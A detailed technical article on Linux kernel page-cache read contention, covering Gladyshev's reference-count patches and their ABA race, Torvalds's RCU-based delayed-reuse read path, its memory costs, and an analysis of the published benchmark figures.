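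Hildenbrand also asked how much time the extra compare-and-swap would add when the kernel frees a page, especially a page of a program's private data, which usually has only one user. Gladyshev expected it to add little, because the core already has the cache line after lowering the count, and said he would try to measure it. The cover letter of version 5 still has only the read benchmark.

### The race that Sashiko pointed out

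Gladyshev posted version 4 on June 8. Among other things, it repaired debug checks that had never fired. In a reply to Gladyshev's *[PATCH v4 0/2] mm*, Morton wrote "Nice numbers" and linked to comments from Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews kernel patches. Twelve days later, Gladyshev reported that Sashiko had found what he called "a funny ABA race".

In an ABA race, a value changes from A to B and back to A while a thread is not looking. A compare-and-swap only checks whether the value is A, so it succeeds as if nothing had happened. Here A is a count of zero, and the race can occur because freeing now takes two steps:

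| What happens | Count |
|---|---|
| Thread 1 drops the last reference, but is interrupted before it can freeze the page | 0 |
| Thread 2, a reader, takes a reference | 1 |
| Thread 2 drops its reference | 0 |
| Thread 2 freezes the page and returns it to the allocator | Frozen |
| Thread 3 gets the page for a different purpose | 1 |
| Thread 3 drops its reference, but has not yet frozen the page | 0 |
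| Thread 1 resumes, finds the zero it expects, and freezes the page | Frozen |

Thread 1 now frees thread 3's page. Thread 3 cannot free it too, because its compare-and-swap fails if the page is already frozen. But thread 1 still treats the page as the kind it was at the start. Different kinds of pages need different cleanup when the kernel frees them, so thread 1 might do the wrong cleanup.

Gladyshev considered this unrealistic because thread 1 would have to pause between two adjacent operations long enough for the page to go through the allocator and come back, perhaps because a very bad hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) had suspended it. But he couldn't prove it was impossible, and he wrote that the patch had a major flaw unless he had missed a fact.

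Torvalds did not see the problem at first. He wrote that any number of threads may see the count reach zero, but only one can freeze the page, and only that one cleans it up. Gladyshev answered that the zero a thread had seen and the zero it later replaced could be "different zeros".

Wilcox doubted the assumption in Gladyshev's example that thread 2 looked the page up again after taking its reference and found it still in place. The kernel removes a page from the index, and from the page tables that map it into programs, before it drops the last reference. A reader that arrives after the count has reached zero should therefore find the page gone, although the code might need more memory barriers to make sure that all cores see the removal first. Wilcox then asked why the second lookup had to succeed. A reader that finds the page gone also drops its reference, and that can bring the count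 to zero too. If so, the order of removal does not prevent the race.

An hour later, Torvalds agreed that there was "a kind of ABA thing" but said it didn't matter. Only one thread does the cleanup, and it must choose the kind of cleanup based on the page itself, not on an earlier assumption about it. He thought the kernel already worked this way, but that the rule was worth making explicit. A reader whose second lookup succeeds is also safe, even if the page has left the cache and come back in the meantime.

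This makes the race harmless wherever the code follows the rule, and the next day Hildenbrand looked for places where it might not. The usual function for dropping a folio runs the folio cleanup when the count reaches zero, even if the page has since become something else. He believed the existing kernel could already do this after a stray reference. In a second message, he found that huge pages were safe because the cleanup checks for them. He was less sure about `page_frag_free`, which returns a page directly to the allocator. If that page had become a folio in the meantime, the folio cleanup would not run.

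Version 5 followed on June 26. Gladyshev wrote that the core idea had not changed, and his list of fixes does not mention the race, so he seems to have accepted that it did no harm. Morton replied that the AI review had again produced comments. On June 27 Rapoport, another memory management developer, reported that version 5 failed one of the kernel's own tests, which checks how Linux handles faulty memory.

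### What reached mainline

The main patch does not appear to have been merged. A preparatory cleanup by Gladyshev limited some counting functions to the one case the kernel used. It entered the kernel in April 2026 and is part of Linux 7.1, according to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/include/linux/page_ref.h, branch v7.1.1* (2026). Torvalds merged Morton's memory management changes for Linux 7.3 on August 21. The list of these changes in the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/mm/filemap.c, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026) does not include Gladyshev's series.

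The list does include a different change to cached reads, Chi Zhiling's series "mm/filemap: reduce unnecessary xarray lookups", which cuts down on searches of a file's index. Morton described it as a small speedup. It saves some work on each read, but readers still compete for the reference count.

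## October 2026: how the new read path copies data without taking a reference

Rudra reports that Torvalds started from the sixth release candidate of Linux 7.3 plus some fixes. His eight patches carry out the plan he mentioned in February 2024. When a folio leaves the page cache, the kernel waits for a grace period to pass before returning its memory to the page allocator. A reader inside an RCU section can therefore copy from a folio without holding a reference to it.

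The 2024 and 2025 patches allowed the memory to be reused and tried to detect this afterwards. *Линус Торвальдс доверил ядро Linux нейросети. Результат удивил даже скептиков* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that the new series prevents the reuse. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс экспериментирует с генерацией изменений к ядру через AI* (2026), the reader needs no extra lock or intermediate buffer. The new path copies the data once without changing the reference count. The ordinary path also copies the data once but changes the count twice, while Shutsemau's patch didn't change the count but copied the data twice.

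### One read from start to finish

News reports on the commit describe the central rule and one case where the kernel falls back to the old path, but they do not list every step of a read. The table fills the gaps with what RCU requires of a reader and what any read from the page cache must check. The code may order or combine these steps differently.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The thread enters an RCU section | Reported |
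| It looks up the file position in the index and gets the address of a folio. If the slot is empty, it uses the old path, which fetches the data from the drive | Any cached read |
| It checks that the folio's data is up to date | Any cached read |
| It compares the position with the length of the file and shortens the read if the file ends sooner | Any cached read |
| It copies the bytes straight to the program's buffer | Reported |
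| It leaves the RCU section | RCU |
| If part of the buffer was not in memory, the copy has failed, and the old path takes over | Reported |

The reader has to check the up-to-date flag because a folio enters the index before its contents arrive from the drive. The kernel sets the flag once the contents are complete. If the flag is clear, the reader has to wait for the drive, which it can't do inside an RCU section, so it leaves the section and uses the old path.

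The new read path skips three steps of the ordinary path. It doesn't raise the reference count, look at the index a second time, or lower the count. After the copy, the reader still has to check how many bytes it copied, but it doesn't have to check whether the page has changed owners, because the kernel prevents that.

Readers can enter and leave the RCU section without bringing the contention back. In the simplest form of RCU, doing so only stops the core from switching to another task during the read. Kernels that allow switching during a read keep a counter for each thread, which other readers do not touch. The cache line with the folio's flags can then stay in every core's cache at once, as long as nothing writes to it.

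### A folio that leaves the cache during the copy

Suppose a program asks for 64 bytes, and an interrupt stops the reader's core when the thread has copied 32 of them. The pause gives another thread time to evict the folio. The times are invented, but of a realistic size:

| Time | Reader | Other threads | State of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | Enters the RCU section, finds the folio, copies 32 bytes | | In the cache |
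| 1 µs | Stops for an interrupt | | In the cache |
| 2 µs | | A thread sets the count to zero and clears the slot in the index | Waiting for a grace period |
| 3 µs | | A second reader finds the slot empty and turns to the drive | Waiting |
| 5 µs | Copies the other 32 bytes and leaves the RCU section | | Waiting |
| 10,000 µs | | The grace period ends, and the kernel returns the page to the allocator | Free |
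| Later | | Another program gets the page and stores a password in it | In use |

All 64 bytes come from the file. Without the delay, the allocator could have handed out the page at 2 microseconds, and the second half of the copy could have put part of the password into the wrong program's buffer.

The reader is safe however long the interrupt lasts. It found the folio in the index, so it had entered its RCU section before the other thread cleared the slot, and the grace period cannot end until it leaves that section. Even if a hypervisor suspended the reader's core for a second, the kernel would not free the page during that time.

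Eviction is only one of the things that can happen to a folio while a thread is copying from it. The existing path, the 2025 patch and the new series handle them differently:

| Event during the copy | Reader holds a reference | Copy first, check the counter (2025) | Delayed reuse (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel tries to evict the folio | The eviction fails because the count is too high | The eviction succeeds. The reader drops its copy and fetches the data from the drive | The eviction succeeds. The reader returns its copy |
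| A program cuts the file to zero length | The folio leaves the index. The reader returns the old bytes, and the page becomes free when it drops its reference | The reader drops its copy, starts over and finds the file empty | The folio leaves the index. The reader returns the old bytes, and the page becomes free after a grace period |
| The kernel tries to migrate the folio | The migration fails, and the kernel may try again later | The posted patch misses the migration and may return another program's data | The migration succeeds. The reader copies from the old page |
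| A program overwrites the same bytes | The reader may get a mixture | The reader may get a mixture | The reader may get a mixture |

The last column is derived from the rule, because the reports do not cover these cases. In the second row, either the old bytes or an empty result is acceptable, because the read and the truncation overlapped and the program cannot determine which came first.

The first and third rows show a small side benefit, which is that readers on the new path do not keep a folio from being evicted or moved. Busy readers that take references can, because a reference makes a reader visible to the rest of the kernel. However, the memory that readers on the new path might be using becomes available later.

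### What the argument depends on

The read is now safe only if every operation that removes a page from the page cache includes the wait. These operations include eviction, truncation and migration, as well as any that takes a page from the cache and gives it to a new owner without going through the allocator. If one of them lacked the wait, a reader could copy the new owner's data into a program's memory, and no later check would catch it.

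Shutsemau's patch had a similar weakness because it relied on every removal changing the sequence counter, and Dickins found that migration did not change it. The October series must likewise account for every route by which memory is released. Missing one would result in a use of freed memory, an error that the kernel's debugging tool KASAN is designed to detect. Antipov reports that Torvalds had not yet run KASAN on the patches.

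Without a reference, a reader must also not use the folio's address after it leaves the RCU section, because the grace period can then end and the kernel may soon reuse the memory at that address. A thread that falls back to the old path therefore has to look up the folio again, or take a reference before it leaves the RCU section.

If the delay does cover every route, it should also make the speculative reference less strange. Piggin warned in 2008 that a new page's count is unstable for one grace period. For memory that comes from the page cache, that period would now pass before the page is allocated again. A reader that looked up a cached folio could no longer raise the count on a network driver's page by accident. In 2025 Torvalds worried about callers that did not seem to check the folio after taking a reference. Those callers could still get a folio that was no longer in the cache,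 but not one that had been reused. The kernel also takes speculative references outside file lookups, for instance when it finds a page through a program's page tables, and a delay that covered only the page cache would not change those.

### When the program's buffer is not in memory

The reports describe only one fallback, for when the file's data is in the cache but the kernel can't copy it because a page of the program's buffer is missing. Linuxiac mentions extra overhead when reads encounter missing pages, and Antipov makes clear that the missing page belongs to the buffer.

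This can happen in ordinary use. The kernel may have moved that part of the program's memory to the drive, or the program may have asked for the memory but not used it yet, since Linux usually supplies a page only when a program first touches it. In both cases the copy causes a page fault, and the kernel may have to sleep to resolve it, which an ordinary RCU reader is not allowed to do.

An exception for this case would be dangerous. A Linux feature called userfaultfd lets a program resolve page faults in its own memory. A program could start a read into a page it manages this way and never resolve the fault. If the kernel waited inside the RCU section, the grace period would never end, and memory removed from the cache anywhere on the machine would accumulate unused. On the old path, the same trick blocks reuse only of the folios the reader holds references to.

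So the copy has to fail instead of waiting. The thread then leaves the RCU section and repeats the read on the old path, where it holds a reference and may sleep. In Torvalds's test of this case, a read took about 6,500 processor cycles instead of 4,100, nearly 60% more.

The failed attempt may already have written some bytes to the buffer. If the buffer covers the last 40 bytes of a page that is present and the first 24 bytes of one that is missing, the first 40 bytes may be written before the copy stops. These bytes came from the file, so the old path can safely continue after them or write them again.

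The fallback's effect depends on how a program manages its buffers. A program that keeps reading into the same buffer should lose the 2,400 cycles only once per page of the buffer, because the old path brings the page into memory and it normally stays there. A program that reads into newly allocated memory every time may lose them on every read.

The measurements that Antipov reports allow a rough estimate of the break-even point:

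- With eight threads on one file, the patches reduced a read from about 2,950 cycles to 725. If a failed attempt always adds 2,400, the gain disappears when nearly half of the reads fail.
- A single thread saved only about 12 nanoseconds per read, or roughly 50 cycles at 4 GHz. For that thread, the gain is gone when about one read in fifty fails.

This matters because most programs are closer to the single-thread case than the eight-thread case. The estimate assumes that a failure takes equally long in both cases, which Torvalds may not have tested.

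### When the file changes during the copy

A grace period, like a reference, doesn't stop a folio's contents from changing, so a reader may still get a mixture of old and new bytes. Chinner's objection about hole punching applies to the October series as much as it did to Shutsemau's patch.

XFS prevents such mixtures with a lock that many readers can hold at once. But each thread that takes the lock has to update the reader count stored in it. As long as XFS works this way, threads reading the same file will compete for the cache line that holds the lock, even if they no longer touch the folio's reference count. Torvalds measured a threefold gain on ext4, where ordinary cached reads do not take this lock. The gain would probably be smaller on XFS.

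Truncation needs more care because it changes how many bytes the read should return. The list of locks at the top of `mm/filemap.c`, in the *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, includes one that file systems take when they truncate a file. An ordinary read of cached data does not take that lock, so it can overlap with a truncation.

If another program cuts a 100-byte file to 5 bytes while a reader is copying the first 64, the folio stays in the cache because the file still uses part of it. The kernel zeroes everything after the fifth byte. The existing path checks the length before it copies, so it returns 64 bytes, some of which may already be zeros. The new path gives the same result if it also checks the length first.

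If the new read path checked the length only after the copy, it would report reading 5 bytes after overwriting 64, as Torvalds warned in 2025. Delayed reuse doesn't prevent this because the folio never left the cache, so the code has to prevent it through the order of its checks.

### Large folios

The kernel may split a large folio into smaller ones without removing it from the cache, for example to free part of its memory. It does this only if nobody holds an unexpected reference, so a reader on the old path prevents the split. The new path takes no reference, so the kernel can split a folio while a reader is copying from it.

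Suppose a folio of 16 pages holds the first 64 KiB of a file, and a program tries to read the byte at position 36,964, which is byte 100 of page 9, counting from zero. The reading thread finds the folio, but before it works out where to copy from, another thread splits the folio into 16 folios of one page each. The reading thread's address for the folio now belongs to a folio that contains only page 0.

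The existing read code divides the file position by the folio's size and uses the remainder as the offset within the folio. With the original size of 65,536 bytes, the remainder is 36,964, which is correct. With the new size of 4,096, it is 100, so the reader would copy from byte 100 of page 0. The program would get data from the wrong place in the file, and the grace period would not prevent this because the memory still belongs to the same file.

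Splitting does not move any data, so a reader that instead counted nine pages from the start of the old folio would still reach the right byte. If the kernel then removed page 9 from the cache, the usual wait would keep its contents in place. The reader could also check the index again after working out the address and start over if the folio had changed. The news reports do not say which method the series uses, or whether it sends large folios to the old path. Hildenbrand raised this problem in 2025, so a reviewer is likely to check for it early.

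### Long reads

Shutsemau's patch only covered reads of up to 1,024 bytes because it used a buffer on the stack. The October series has no such buffer, so that reason for a limit no longer applies. OpenNET calls the series an optimisation for reading small blocks, and Linuxiac writes that it lets "certain reads" avoid references, but neither gives a maximum size.

A higher limit could be worthwhile. In Shutsemau's measurements, reads of 4,096 bytes were too long for his patch and ran less than half as fast on one small file as on separate files. If the new path accepts reads of this length, they could become more than twice as fast when many threads share a file. Much longer reads would speed up less because copying takes most of their time.

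A long copy holds up the grace period. At 10 GB per second, copying 4 KiB takes about 0.4 microseconds, too short to affect a wait of several milliseconds. Copying 1 GiB takes about a tenth of a second, longer than the few tens of milliseconds that McKenney gave for a typical grace period on an idle system. During that time, the kernel could not free any memory removed from the cache since the copy began.

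A long read would therefore have to use many short RCU sections, perhaps one for each folio, or fall back to the old path. Using several sections is safe because each one begins with a new lookup. Other threads can change the file between sections, but they can also do so during a long read on the old path.

Some kernels also let a core switch to another task while a thread is inside an RCU section. The grace period then can't end until the interrupted thread runs again and leaves the section, so even a 16-byte read can delay it if more urgent work keeps the core busy. A reader that stops inside an RCU section delays the release of every folio removed from the cache in the meantime, whereas one that stops while holding a reference delays only the release of its own folio.

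## What delaying the reuse of memory costs, and which parts of the kernel change

A reader on the new path doesn't record that it is copying from a folio, so the kernel can't tell which folios have readers when it removes them from the cache. It has to wait for a grace period before reusing the memory of any removed folio, including the great majority that nobody is reading. As Rudra puts it, more memory sits idle for a moment. The amount depends on how fast folios leave the cache and how long the grace period lasts.

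### The parts of the kernel involved

News reports give the number of patches, eight, but do not list them. The commit's title begins with "mm:", the usual prefix for changes to memory management. Beyond that, the rule that memory must wait before reuse shows which parts of the kernel have to take part:

| Part of the kernel | What it has to do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| File reading code | Copy inside an RCU section without a reference, and use the old path if the copy fails | Reported |
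| Removal of folios from the cache | Make every removed folio wait, whether it leaves by eviction, truncation or migration | The rule is reported, the list of routes is inferred |
| Freeing code or page allocator | Hold the memory until the grace period ends | The wait is reported, its place in the code is not |
| File systems | Probably nothing | Inferred |
| Code for particular processors | Perhaps turn the new path off | Inferred from the 2025 patch |

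The 2025 patch by Shutsemau and Torvalds changed only three files. Nearly all the new lines were in `mm/filemap.c`, which contains the reading code, and the other two files set up the sequence counter. The patch didn't change how the kernel frees memory, but the October series has to.

File systems such as ext4, XFS and Btrfs pass ordinary cached reads to a shared function, `filemap_read`, so a change there should apply to them without changes to their own code. tmpfs, which Gladyshev used for his benchmark, has its own read function and would need a separate change.

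The kernel could wait in either of two places. The thread that removes a folio could keep the page cache's reference and let RCU drop it after the grace period, so the allocator would not have to change. This suits truncation better than eviction, which sets the reference count to zero before it removes the folio. Or the thread could drop the reference immediately, and the freeing code could hold the pages back. But by then the kernel has cleared the folio's pointer to its file, so the freeing code would need another way to recognise memory from the page cache. Without one, it would have to delay the reuse of all freed memory, including memory that held programs' private data.

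### From removal to the next owner

For a one-page folio that the kernel evicts, the two schemes compare like this:

| Stage | Immediate reuse | Delayed reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The kernel sets the count to zero and clears the slot in the index | The same |
| Afterwards | The page joins the current core's list of free pages | The folio joins a queue for RCU |
| Wait | None | Usually tens of milliseconds |
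| Return | Already complete | RCU runs a callback, a function that hands the page to the allocator |
| Next use | Possibly within microseconds, often on the same core | Any time after the callback |

The queue doesn't have to take up extra memory. While a folio is in the cache, 16 bytes of its record hold pointers that link it into the kernel's lists. Once the folio is out of the cache, RCU can use those bytes instead. This is useful because the kernel removes the most folios when it is short of memory.

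A folio can wait longer than one grace period. Suppose grace periods last 20 milliseconds and follow each other without a break. If a folio leaves the cache 5 milliseconds into one, a reader may have found it in that time, and the current grace period does not wait for that reader. The folio therefore waits for the remaining 15 milliseconds and then the whole next grace period, 35 milliseconds in total. The callback may run later still, because RCU normally runs callbacks in small batches to avoid keeping a core busy for long.

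Delayed reuse also slightly slows the next owner's work. In *Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO* (2024), McKenney mentions that Wilcox had often warned of additional cache misses. When the kernel reuses a page immediately, the core's own cache still holds the page's record, along with some of its data if a program has just written it, as with a short-lived temporary file. Tens of milliseconds later, other data has probably displaced both, so the core has to fetch them from memory again.

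### How much memory waits

The memory held back is roughly the rate of removal multiplied by the length of a grace period. In the same exchange, Overstreet expected the page cache to release gigabytes per second, or tens of gigabytes on large machines. Besides the usual tens of milliseconds, McKenney mentioned grace periods of a full second, which occur when a reader takes that long. The rates and durations in this table are assumptions based on those estimates:

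| Removal rate | Grace period | Least memory waiting | Most memory waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GB/s | 20 ms | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| 2 GB/s | 20 ms | 40 MB | 80 MB |
| 20 GB/s | 20 ms | 400 MB | 800 MB |
| 2 GB/s | 1 s | 2 GB | 4 GB |

The third column is the product and applies just after a grace period ends. The last column is twice as large because folios from two whole grace periods are waiting just before the next grace period ends.

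A removal rate of 2 GB per second is realistic when a program reads through a file larger than memory. Once the cache is full, the kernel has to evict old data as fast as the drive supplies new data. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, 80 MB is half a percent, which few people would notice, but the delay in the last row would tie up as much as a quarter of the memory. An ordinary grace period waits for RCU readers throughout the kernel, so the slow reader could be in code unrelated to files.

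Most machines will usually be near the first row or below it. While memory is free, the cache grows and the kernel has little reason to evict anything. Deleting a large cached file causes a short burst of removals from the cache, but a machine with memory to spare can wait to reuse what the file occupied.

McKenney was less worried than Overstreet about the load on RCU. Its test suite runs loops that queue callbacks without limit in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory, and its developers treat running out of memory there as a bug. He added that RCU's load depends on the number of requests per second on each core, not on the number of bytes. Overstreet answered that he had no doubt RCU could handle the callbacks, but he was concerned that the memory waiting to be reused would grow and push useful data out of the caches.

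Large folios make it important to distinguish the number of callbacks from the amount of memory they free. If each folio has its own callback, removing 2 GB per second takes about 490,000 callbacks per second with 4 KiB folios, but fewer than 1,000 with 2 MiB folios. By default, RCU takes extra steps to catch up when about 10,000 callbacks are waiting on one core, which is 41 MB of the small folios or 21 GB of the large ones. Large folios therefore reduce RCU's work but make this safeguard much less useful, which supports Overstreet's point.

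### When memory is short

The kernel mostly evicts cached folios because something else needs the memory. With immediate reuse, a thread that finds no free page can evict a few dozen old folios and have a page microseconds later. If reuse is delayed, the evicted memory is unavailable for tens of milliseconds, so the thread has to wait, evict more folios, or give up. Code that handles a network packet during an interrupt cannot wait, so it depends on the kernel's small reserve of free memory.

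Linux tries to avoid such situations by evicting memory in the background before free memory runs out. By default, on a machine with 16 GiB, this starts when free memory falls to a certain level, and threads have to help once it has fallen by roughly another 16 MiB. Programs that allocate 2 GB per second use up that margin in about 8 milliseconds, less than half of a 20-millisecond grace period. An administrator can already configure the kernel to start evicting earlier, but that would leave even more memory unused.

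The kernel might also evict too much. Suppose it needs 10 MB and can evict 2 GB per second. It has evicted enough after 5 milliseconds, but the amount of free memory does not rise until at least 20 milliseconds after the start. If it continues until then, it evicts 40 MB, and programs may have to read some of the extra 30 MB from the drive again. Overstreet wanted to stop reclaim, the part of the kernel that looks for memory to free, from trying "harder and harder" when it needs to wait for the grace period to end.

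In this example, the kernel could use Overstreet's count of waiting memory to detect that 10 MB would soon be free, and stop evicting. McKenney objected that there was no reasonable way to estimate how much memory RCU's callbacks would release. That is a serious problem for RCU in general, since a callback can free anything, but a smaller one for the page cache. The kernel can read the size of every folio it removes, so it could keep a separate total for folios.

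They also disagreed about when the kernel should speed RCU up. McKenney had already mentioned that some interfaces for this existed, and he suggested that reclaim could notify RCU whenever it was running. Overstreet thought this was the wrong signal because some important workloads keep reclaim running all the time. As long as grace periods end at a steady rate, the amount of waiting memory stays bounded and RCU doesn't need to speed up. He preferred requesting an expedited grace period, which the kernel forces to end sooner, only when too much memory was waiting.

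McKenney agreed that this might be necessary but warned of serious side effects. An expedited grace period sends interrupts to many cores. On kernels that can switch tasks in the middle of an RCU section, it also raises the priority of tasks that were switched out there. It would not shorten the delay in the last row of the table, which is caused by a slow reader.

Another possibility is a shrinker, a function that reclaim calls to free memory held by part of the kernel. RCU used to have one, but its developers removed it because it did not help. LWN describes a simpler shrinker for a list on which RCU delays some callbacks for longer. It cannot free memory immediately because it must first start a grace period, and the amount it will free is unknown. Memory management developer Michal Hocko thought a shrinker was probably the wrong approach, since the kernel can call shrinkers even when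 memory is not short.

McKenney also considered replacing ordinary RCU for this purpose. With SRCU, a variant that tracks each group of readers separately, the page cache would wait only for its own readers, so a slow reader elsewhere in the kernel could no longer delay the freeing of gigabytes of cached data. But an SRCU reader needs a memory barrier on entering and leaving, which could cancel out much of the roughly 12 nanoseconds that Torvalds's patches save a single thread on each read. SRCU also has no good way to speed up a reader that has lost its core. McKenney's other suggestions included a special kind of RCU for reclaim, like those that the kernel's tracing code uses, and making no change, in case ordinary RCU proved good enough.

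The October patch series allows the test that McKenney wanted before choosing a remedy, but news reports don't mention any special handling for memory shortages. Linuxiac lists memory allocation behaviour and the overhead of delayed reuse among the issues Torvalds left unresolved.

### Memory allocation

Linuxiac does not explain what Torvalds meant by memory allocation behaviour. The most obvious problem with delaying reuse is a memory shortage, but the delay can also cause problems when plenty of memory is free.

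The delay would also affect the allocation of large blocks. A 2 MiB block on an x86 machine consists of 512 neighbouring pages, and the kernel cannot allocate it while even one of them is waiting for an RCU grace period. Some kernel code empties such blocks by migrating their contents elsewhere, either to provide contiguous memory for devices or to prepare for removing memory from a running machine. At present, a page is normally free soon after its contents have moved. With the delay, it could be empty but not yet free, and this code would have to wait for RCU or try again.

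Delaying reuse also affects memory limits. Linux can cap the memory of a group of programs, such as a container, and cached file data counts towards the cap. The kernel normally subtracts a folio from the group's total when it frees the folio. If it subtracted the folio only after the wait, a container with a 256 MB limit that read through a large file at 2 GB per second would have 40 to 80 MB of its limit taken up by folios waiting to be reused. If the kernel subtracted the folio before the wait, the container could exceed its limit by the same amount.

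### Compatibility

Linuxiac gives no details about the compatibility concerns either, but the earlier proposals suggest some candidates.

On some older processors, the same memory can appear in the cache twice, under two different addresses, and the kernel may have to flush one copy before it can safely read the other. Syzbot, an automatic kernel tester, has a copy of the 2025 patch that turns off the short-read path on every architecture with its own function for this kind of flushing. Ordinary x86 kernels have no such function, but 64-bit Arm kernels do, mainly to keep program code up to date. The same check in the October series would exclude many servers and nearly all phones, including the Arm systems with 64 KiB pages on which Wilcox expected contention to be worst. A narrower check would avoid this, as would performing the same flush as the old path.

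Another candidate is code that sets a folio's count to zero to keep readers away, as migration does. Dickins (2025) guessed in *mm/filemap* that few other functions did this, but he had not searched for them. Delayed reuse protects a reader if such a function removes and frees the folio, but not if it keeps the folio and changes it, as when the kernel splits a large one. Someone still has to check these functions for the October series, though missing one should usually have less severe consequences than in 2025.

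Code that takes speculative references should continue to work, but the series cannot replace all of it. Torvalds already wanted to replace it in February 2023, when he asked whether the kernel should just "bite the bullet" and free page cache memory through RCU, so that it would no longer need the function that takes these references. Wilcox (2023), in *Linux regressions report for mainline*, replied that lookups in a program's own address space would still need that function unless the kernel also delayed the reuse of every page that any program had ever mapped, including pages that belong to drivers.

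Delaying the reuse of programs' private data as well as cached files would simplify the kernel more but also hold back much more memory. When a program with 8 GB of private data exited, the kernel would have to wait before reusing any of that memory. In 2023, Wilcox saw a good reason for the narrower change, which could speed up very short reads without copying the data twice. When he called delayed freeing too risky a year later, he was thinking of both private data and cached files. According to the news reports, the October patches delay only memory that leaves the cache, so his objection applies to them only in part.

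### Possible regressions

The patches often help some programs and hurt others. A server whose threads keep reading the same small file saves time on every read and removes almost nothing from the cache. A backup program typically reads each file once, in large pieces, so it gains little from a faster lookup. It also fills the cache with data that won't be needed again. The kernel must evict that data and, with the new series, wait before reusing the memory. If both programs run on one machine, the backup makes memory scarcer for the server too.

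A regression could therefore go unnoticed in a benchmark that rereads one cached file, since no folios leave the cache during the test. A better test would read files larger than memory while other programs allocated memory. It would record how long each allocation took, because the average speed could stay the same while a few allocations took tens of milliseconds longer. Repeating the test with a slow RCU reader in the kernel and with a container close to its memory limit would also help.

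### Missing pages

The overhead that Linuxiac reports for missing memory pages comes from failed copies into the program's buffer, not from missing file data. If the file's data is missing, the new path adds only a short index lookup before the kernel falls back to the old path. The old path then fetches the data from the drive, which takes tens of microseconds even on a fast drive, so the extra lookup makes almost no difference.

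## What Torvalds measured on a laptop

The published gains come from a small benchmark on one laptop. Linuxiac reports that Torvalds used a machine with an Intel Core i7-8565U, a four-core processor from 2018. Each core can run two threads at once, but they share most of its circuits, so eight threads have much less computing power than they would on eight cores. In the test, every thread repeatedly read 16 bytes from the same cached file on ext4. Torvalds had switched off some of the kernel's security mitigations, which guard against processor flaws and often slow each entry into the kernel.

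### Reads per second and time per read

OpenNET gives the results as ranges, which presumably show how much they varied from run to run. The figures count the reads of all threads together. The last column compares the closest and the most distant ends of the two ranges:

| Threads | Before (million reads/s) | After (million reads/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9–8.1 | 8.8–8.9 | 9–13% |
| 4, on separate cores | 8.9–11.6 | 25–26 | 2.2–2.9 times |
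| 8 | 9.9–10.4 | 30–33 | 2.9–3.3 times |

The ranges before and after do not overlap in any row, so even the small gain for one thread is probably real.

The time each thread spends on a read is the number of threads divided by the total throughput. For example, if eight threads complete 10 million reads per second in total, each thread completes 1.25 million per second, or one every 800 nanoseconds.

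| Threads | Time per read before | Time per read after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123–127 ns | 112–114 ns |
| 4 | 345–449 ns | 154–160 ns |
| 8 | 769–808 ns | 242–267 ns |

A single thread saves about 12 nanoseconds. No other core is using the cache line in that case, so this is roughly how long the skipped steps take. Falcato measured about 3 nanoseconds for one uncontended change to a counter on an AMD laptop. If the Intel processor is similar, the two changes to the reference count account for about half of the saving, and the second look at the index may explain much of the rest.

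With eight threads, the patches save more than 500 nanoseconds per read. Threads used to spend nearly all of that time waiting for the cache line.

These gains resemble those of Shutsemau's 2025 patch, which made reads of one small file 2.8 times as fast with 16 threads and reads of separate files about 10% faster. The comparison is loose because he used a different machine, but the October series does not look much faster than his patch for short reads. That makes sense because copying 16 bytes twice takes barely longer than copying them once.

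### What each extra thread adds

The midpoints of the ranges show how much throughput the additional threads contributed:

| Thread | Added before (million reads/s) | Added after (million reads/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Second to fourth, each | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Fifth to eighth, each | about 0 | 1.5 |

On the old path, seven extra threads together added about 2 million reads per second, a quarter of what the first thread did alone. On the new path, they added about 23 million. The old path's results with four threads varied by 30%, so the second to fourth threads may each have added anywhere from 0.3 million to 1.2 million.

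On the new path, the fifth to eighth threads add less speed because they have to share cores with the first four. Even four threads on separate cores reach only 72% of four times the speed of one. Some contention could remain, but a drop in the laptop's clock speed is a more likely cause. The i7-8565U can run a single core at up to 4.6 GHz, but its standard 15-watt power limit makes it slow down when all four cores are busy.

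Antipov reports cycle counts that support this. A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. With eight threads, each read took 2,950 cycles before the patches and 725 after. Dividing these counts by the times above gives clock speeds of about 3.7 GHz and 2.9 GHz, provided that the counts and times come from comparable runs. A core uses less power waiting for a cache line than executing instructions, so the processor could run at a higher clock speed under the old kernel while completing fewer reads. The patches cut the cycles per read about fourfold, and a machine that can keep its clock speed up might see a speedup closer to that.

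### What the 99.92% refers to

According to OpenNET, eight threads, each reading 16 bytes, spend 99.92% of their time waiting for access to the reference count. *Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* (2026), a news item on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, repeats the figure, citing OpenNET.

The wait can't have taken 99.92% of the time. If a read took 800 nanoseconds, that would leave about 0.6 nanoseconds for everything else, including entering the kernel and searching the index. Removing the wait would also make reads more than a thousand times as fast, but Torvalds measured a threefold gain. His results suggest that about two thirds of the time went into waiting for the count and changing it.

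A Chinese article reposted on the news site PEdaily instead describes the figure as a share of "load HITMs". A load HITM occurs when a core reads a cache line and has to fetch it from another core's cache, which holds a changed copy. The kernel's profiling tool, perf, can sample these events and sort them by cache line. By that description, 99.92% of the sampled events involved the line with the reference count.

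This version fits the other results. It shows that nearly all the contention was in one place, but not how long the threads waited there. It also helps explain why removing the count worked so well. If the threads had competed just as heavily for a second cache line, they would have kept waiting for it.

### The 23-fold headline

On October 16, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reported in its headline a 23-fold gain in a synthetic test. The French site Developpez repeated the number in *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif*, but expected a much smaller effect in real use, mainly on servers.

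The 23-fold figure cannot describe throughput in Torvalds's test. The largest gain consistent with his ranges is 3.3-fold, and even the best patched result with eight threads is only 4.2 times the worst unpatched result with one. A 23-fold gain would require eight threads to complete about 230 million reads per second, or one every 35 nanoseconds per thread. A single thread running alone on the patched kernel takes more than 110 nanoseconds per read.

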